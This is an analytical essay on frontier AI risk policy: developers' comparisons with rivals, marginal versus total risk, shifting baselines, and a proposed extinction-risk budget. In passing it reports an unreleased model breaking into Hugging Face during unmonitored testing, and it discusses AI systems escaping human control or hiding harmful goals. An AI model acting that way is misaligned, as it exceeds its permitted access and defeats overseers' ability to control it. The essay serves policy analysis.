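Anthropic may now go ahead even when AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it may cite the risk from rivals' systems as part of its reason. It then has to report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must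 explicitly approve the report. These duties make the reasoning easier to criticise, and they cover the benefits that the three steps above leave out. They don't set a level of total risk above which Anthropic can no longer use the comparison to justify going ahead.

The policy also makes promises about AI that could automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress, but these depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a system, it would delay its own until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that all the other developers of such systems could make that argument, it would match or exceed their safety. The first promise doesn't apply in a close race, and the second doesn't apply if even one of those developers can't make the argument. Anthropic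 says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't committed to it.

Williams and colleagues found comparisons with rivals' models, some of them only implied, in four other companies' policies as of October 2025. Google DeepMind might apply weaker security to a model if it was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon asked how much a model would help someone beyond the tools already available, and Microsoft expressly included AI models that anyone can download. Meta treated a model's risk as critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies each built a model that could guide a terrorist to the same weapon, neither model's risk would count as critical, because the terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how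 Meta applies the definition.

### When restraint achieves little

Suppose anyone can download a model that explains how to make a dangerous virus. A second company with an equally capable model could block such explanations, but if 990 out of 1,000 would-be terrorists would switch to the first model, the second company's safeguards would stop ten people at most. The safeguards would also turn away biologists with good reasons to ask. Safeguards can also take a lot of computing power. According to Constantin, the new monitoring that OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs needs about 20% more.

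Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

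This argument gives a company a good reason to continue if its presence makes the technology safer. It is much weaker for governments, because they can restrain every company at once. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also use the argument, and Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others.

Dropping a promise may also make rivals less likely to believe later ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a promise not to move ahead when that would be dangerous among the commitments the company abandoned. Promises that depend on rivals' behaviour can prevent a race only if the rivals believe them.

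### Why the total can rise anyway

The virus example works because a terrorist can switch to another model, but many harms don't involve anyone looking for a model to help them cause harm. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, the user is no better off because a rival's chatbot would have done the same. Williams and colleagues point out that accident risks grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose one company's chatbot seriously harms one in a million of its users each year, while a second company's, with better safeguards, harms one in ten million. If each has 100 million users, together they harm 110 people a year. If the second company lowers its safeguards to match the first, the total rises to 200.

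The risk of AI systems escaping human control also grows with the number of dangerous models. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

They also think a second dangerous model could add risk even in cases of deliberate misuse. A terrorist might not know which model is most helpful, or might find a downloaded model too hard to run. Someone who can use both might get further with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

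Before it relaxes its safeguards, a company has to judge correctly that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying those safeguards would not raise the total risk. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always work them out from how a model behaves.

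Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold for stronger protection, but it applied the protection anyway. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under a clause about competitors, a company could remove safeguards because it misjudged another company's model.

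Other industries seldom reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add relatively little risk if several others already have it. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, which limits how high the baseline risk can rise.

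### Three developers who each add little

A company can estimate its marginal risk correctly and still contribute to a disaster. Suppose three developers are trying to build superintelligence. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and only a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough by then that it doesn't kill everyone. Each is equally likely to be first. The first system determines the outcome, because it either kills everyone or prevents anyone from building a misaligned one later.

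With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first system is misaligned in nine cases out of ten, so the chance that everyone dies is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.3%. The same calculation for one and two developers gives the other rows.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Chance that everyone dies | Added by the last developer |
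|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that if it withdrew, the risk would fall by only 2.9 percentage points. Their three contributions add up to 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. No developer takes responsibility for the rest, because each believes the other two would have caused it anyway. A regulator who approved every project with a marginal risk below three points would approve all three.

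The gap is even wider if the developers' chances of success are linked. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence is feasible for all three developers, and otherwise it is feasible for none. The total risk is then 72% whether there is one developer or three. With two or more developers, each has a marginal risk of zero.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

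Marginal risk is much less misleading when the dangers are small and independent, because the developers' contributions then add up to almost the total risk.

A developer may also believe that its presence makes catastrophe less likely, which is a better defence than having a small marginal risk. If the third developer had a 50% chance of aligning its system while the other two had 10%, its arrival would lower the chance that everyone dies from 86.4% to 76.1%. With only about a 19% chance of aligning its system, its arrival would leave the risk unchanged. But the other two might respond by hurrying, which would reduce or eliminate the benefit. Even with the full benefit, a 76% chance of extinction would be a reason for a government to stop all three.

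### A baseline that moves

Standards can also slip without anyone making a decision that looks reckless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains how this depends on the baseline with which new risk is compared. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes whenever a company releases a more dangerous one.

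Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic was 0.1% with the technology of 2023, and a company may release a model if it adds no more than 0.02 percentage points. Each new model is a little more useful to terrorists than the last and adds exactly that much. Every model passes if the company uses a post-AI baseline, which includes the risk from earlier models. After 30 models, the yearly risk is 0.7%, seven times the 2023 level. If the company uses the 2023 baseline instead, the second model fails because it brings the total increase to 0.04 points.

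The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls this gradual increase "risk creep". It adds that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. In the example, a single release that raised the risk to 0.7% would have the same effect as the 30 small ones, and if the model were downloadable, nobody could take it back. Competitors could then release equally dangerous models and report a marginal risk near zero.

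The Forum also sees problems with a fixed baseline. Without industry-wide standards, a developer that held itself to 2023 risk levels might fall behind less careful rivals and be unable to maintain that commitment. Risk also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment that could make a pandemic easier to start or better vaccines that could make one easier to stop.

Anthropic uses both a fixed baseline and a current one. When it decides whether a model could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. When it decides whether to proceed despite a high risk across the industry, it may consider what its rivals are doing now. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds fairly little to the total. That at least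 means the 2023 comparison isn't dropped once every developer has a dangerous model.

A fixed baseline still doesn't cap total risk if regulators apply it to one model at a time, because 30 companies could each add 0.02 points to the 2023 level.

### Limits on absolute risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies set risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. For example, a company might specify that its system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions, so they recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards, and use risk thresholds to help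 set them. They considered regulators the most legitimate choice to ultimately set the limits.

Their example limits an increase in risk, so it also needs a baseline. If companies kept updating that baseline, the limit would drift like any other marginal limit. A limit on absolute risk has to apply to total risk.

Companies adopted capability thresholds but mostly left out the risk thresholds meant to justify them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, scored almost every company below 10% for setting a risk tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum holds that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding how much risk the benefits justify requires public debate. That is a fair reason for companies not to have the final say, but they can still publish the number they are using in the meantime.

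Companies have since begun to explain their overall judgements in more detail. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months in which it must assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Such phrases are hard to compare with a limit, because one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another may take it to mean 0.01%, which is a very large difference for a danger that could end in human extinction.

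OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that rewards a model for good results. It doubts that it can yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of ability.

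### A risk budget for AI

Regulators of radiation and pesticides cap total exposure and divide the allowance among the sources, but nobody has done this for AI.

Suppose governments agreed that the chance of human extinction from all causes must stay below 100 in a million a year, or about 1% a century. That limit is generous, since with eight billion people alive it allows 800,000 expected deaths a year. If the dangers other than AI came to 60 in a million, 40 would be left. Governments might keep ten in reserve for mistakes in the estimates and allot the other 30 to AI. Five developers with equal shares would get six in a million each, which would have to cover everything they did in a year, not just their latest release. If a sixth developer joined them, each share would fall to five.

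A reckless developer makes its rivals' systems look safer when marginal risk is measured against a post-AI baseline, but under a budget it leaves those rivals less room for risk. If one developer's systems used up 20 of the 30, the other four would have only ten to share and would need stronger safeguards. This burdens the careful developers and could push them out while the reckless one carried on, so a budget works only if someone can force the reckless developer back to its own share.

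A yearly risk budget must also cover one-off decisions. A launch with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction would use up AI's whole share for 33 years. Governments could let a developer borrow from future years, but they would then have to refuse later projects. A developer that expected superintelligence to solve every later problem would also be tempted to borrow without limit.

The existing dangers may already exceed the ceiling. Ord's rough estimates imply a risk of about 7.4% a century from everything except AI, which is about 770 in a million a year. The ceiling is 100, so AI would get no share at all. Governments could respond in several ways:

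- They could refuse all new risks until the old ones fell below the ceiling. This would also rule out an AI system that added 30 in a million but cut the other dangers from 770 to 600, even though the total would fall to about 630.
- They could allow a new risk only if it lowered the total, and only if no safer method would lower it as much. Developers would have to show that the reduction was real before they could count it, since a company could otherwise pay for a definite risk with a hoped-for cure.
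- They could raise the ceiling to 800. This would bring back the argument from accepted risk, because the only reason for choosing 800 would be that people already live with 770.

The second rule seems best, though it depends heavily on forecasts of how AI would affect existing risks. A government could rely less on those forecasts by reducing the existing risks directly, which would make room under the ceiling whether or not AI helped.

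Someone would also have to divide AI's share. Companies have an interest in the result, and Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers. A national regulator could divide a share among its country's companies, but governments would first have to agree on national shares, and each would want a large one. Giving every company an equal share would encourage developers to split in two. An auction would favour the richest companies, whose products might not be the most useful. Basing shares on public benefit would require officials to predict that benefit.

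A fixed share of the allowed risk, however governments divided it, would give developers a reason to make their systems safer, because a safer system would leave them room to do more. This fits the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

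The main obstacle is measuring the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger's estimate is about 10,000 in a million a year, more than 300 times AI's share of 30 in a million. The bottom of Freitas-Groff's range is about two in a million, well within that share. Nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to hide harmful goals, how well its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere, or how much a race to build AI adds to the risk of war. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count that added risk of war against AI's share or among the other dangers.

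Some parts of a risk budget would be easier to check than others. Suppose a developer allots one in a million from its share of the budget to the risk that someone uses its model to make a virus that kills everyone, and analysts put that risk at 100 in a million without safeguards. The safeguards then have to stop 99% of attempts. If testers make 300 independent and realistic attempts and all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the safeguards are that good, at least against attackers like the testers. But the analysts' figure of 100 in a million would still be a guess. If the true figure were 1,000 in a million, the same safeguards would pass the same test, but the risk would be ten times the amount allotted.
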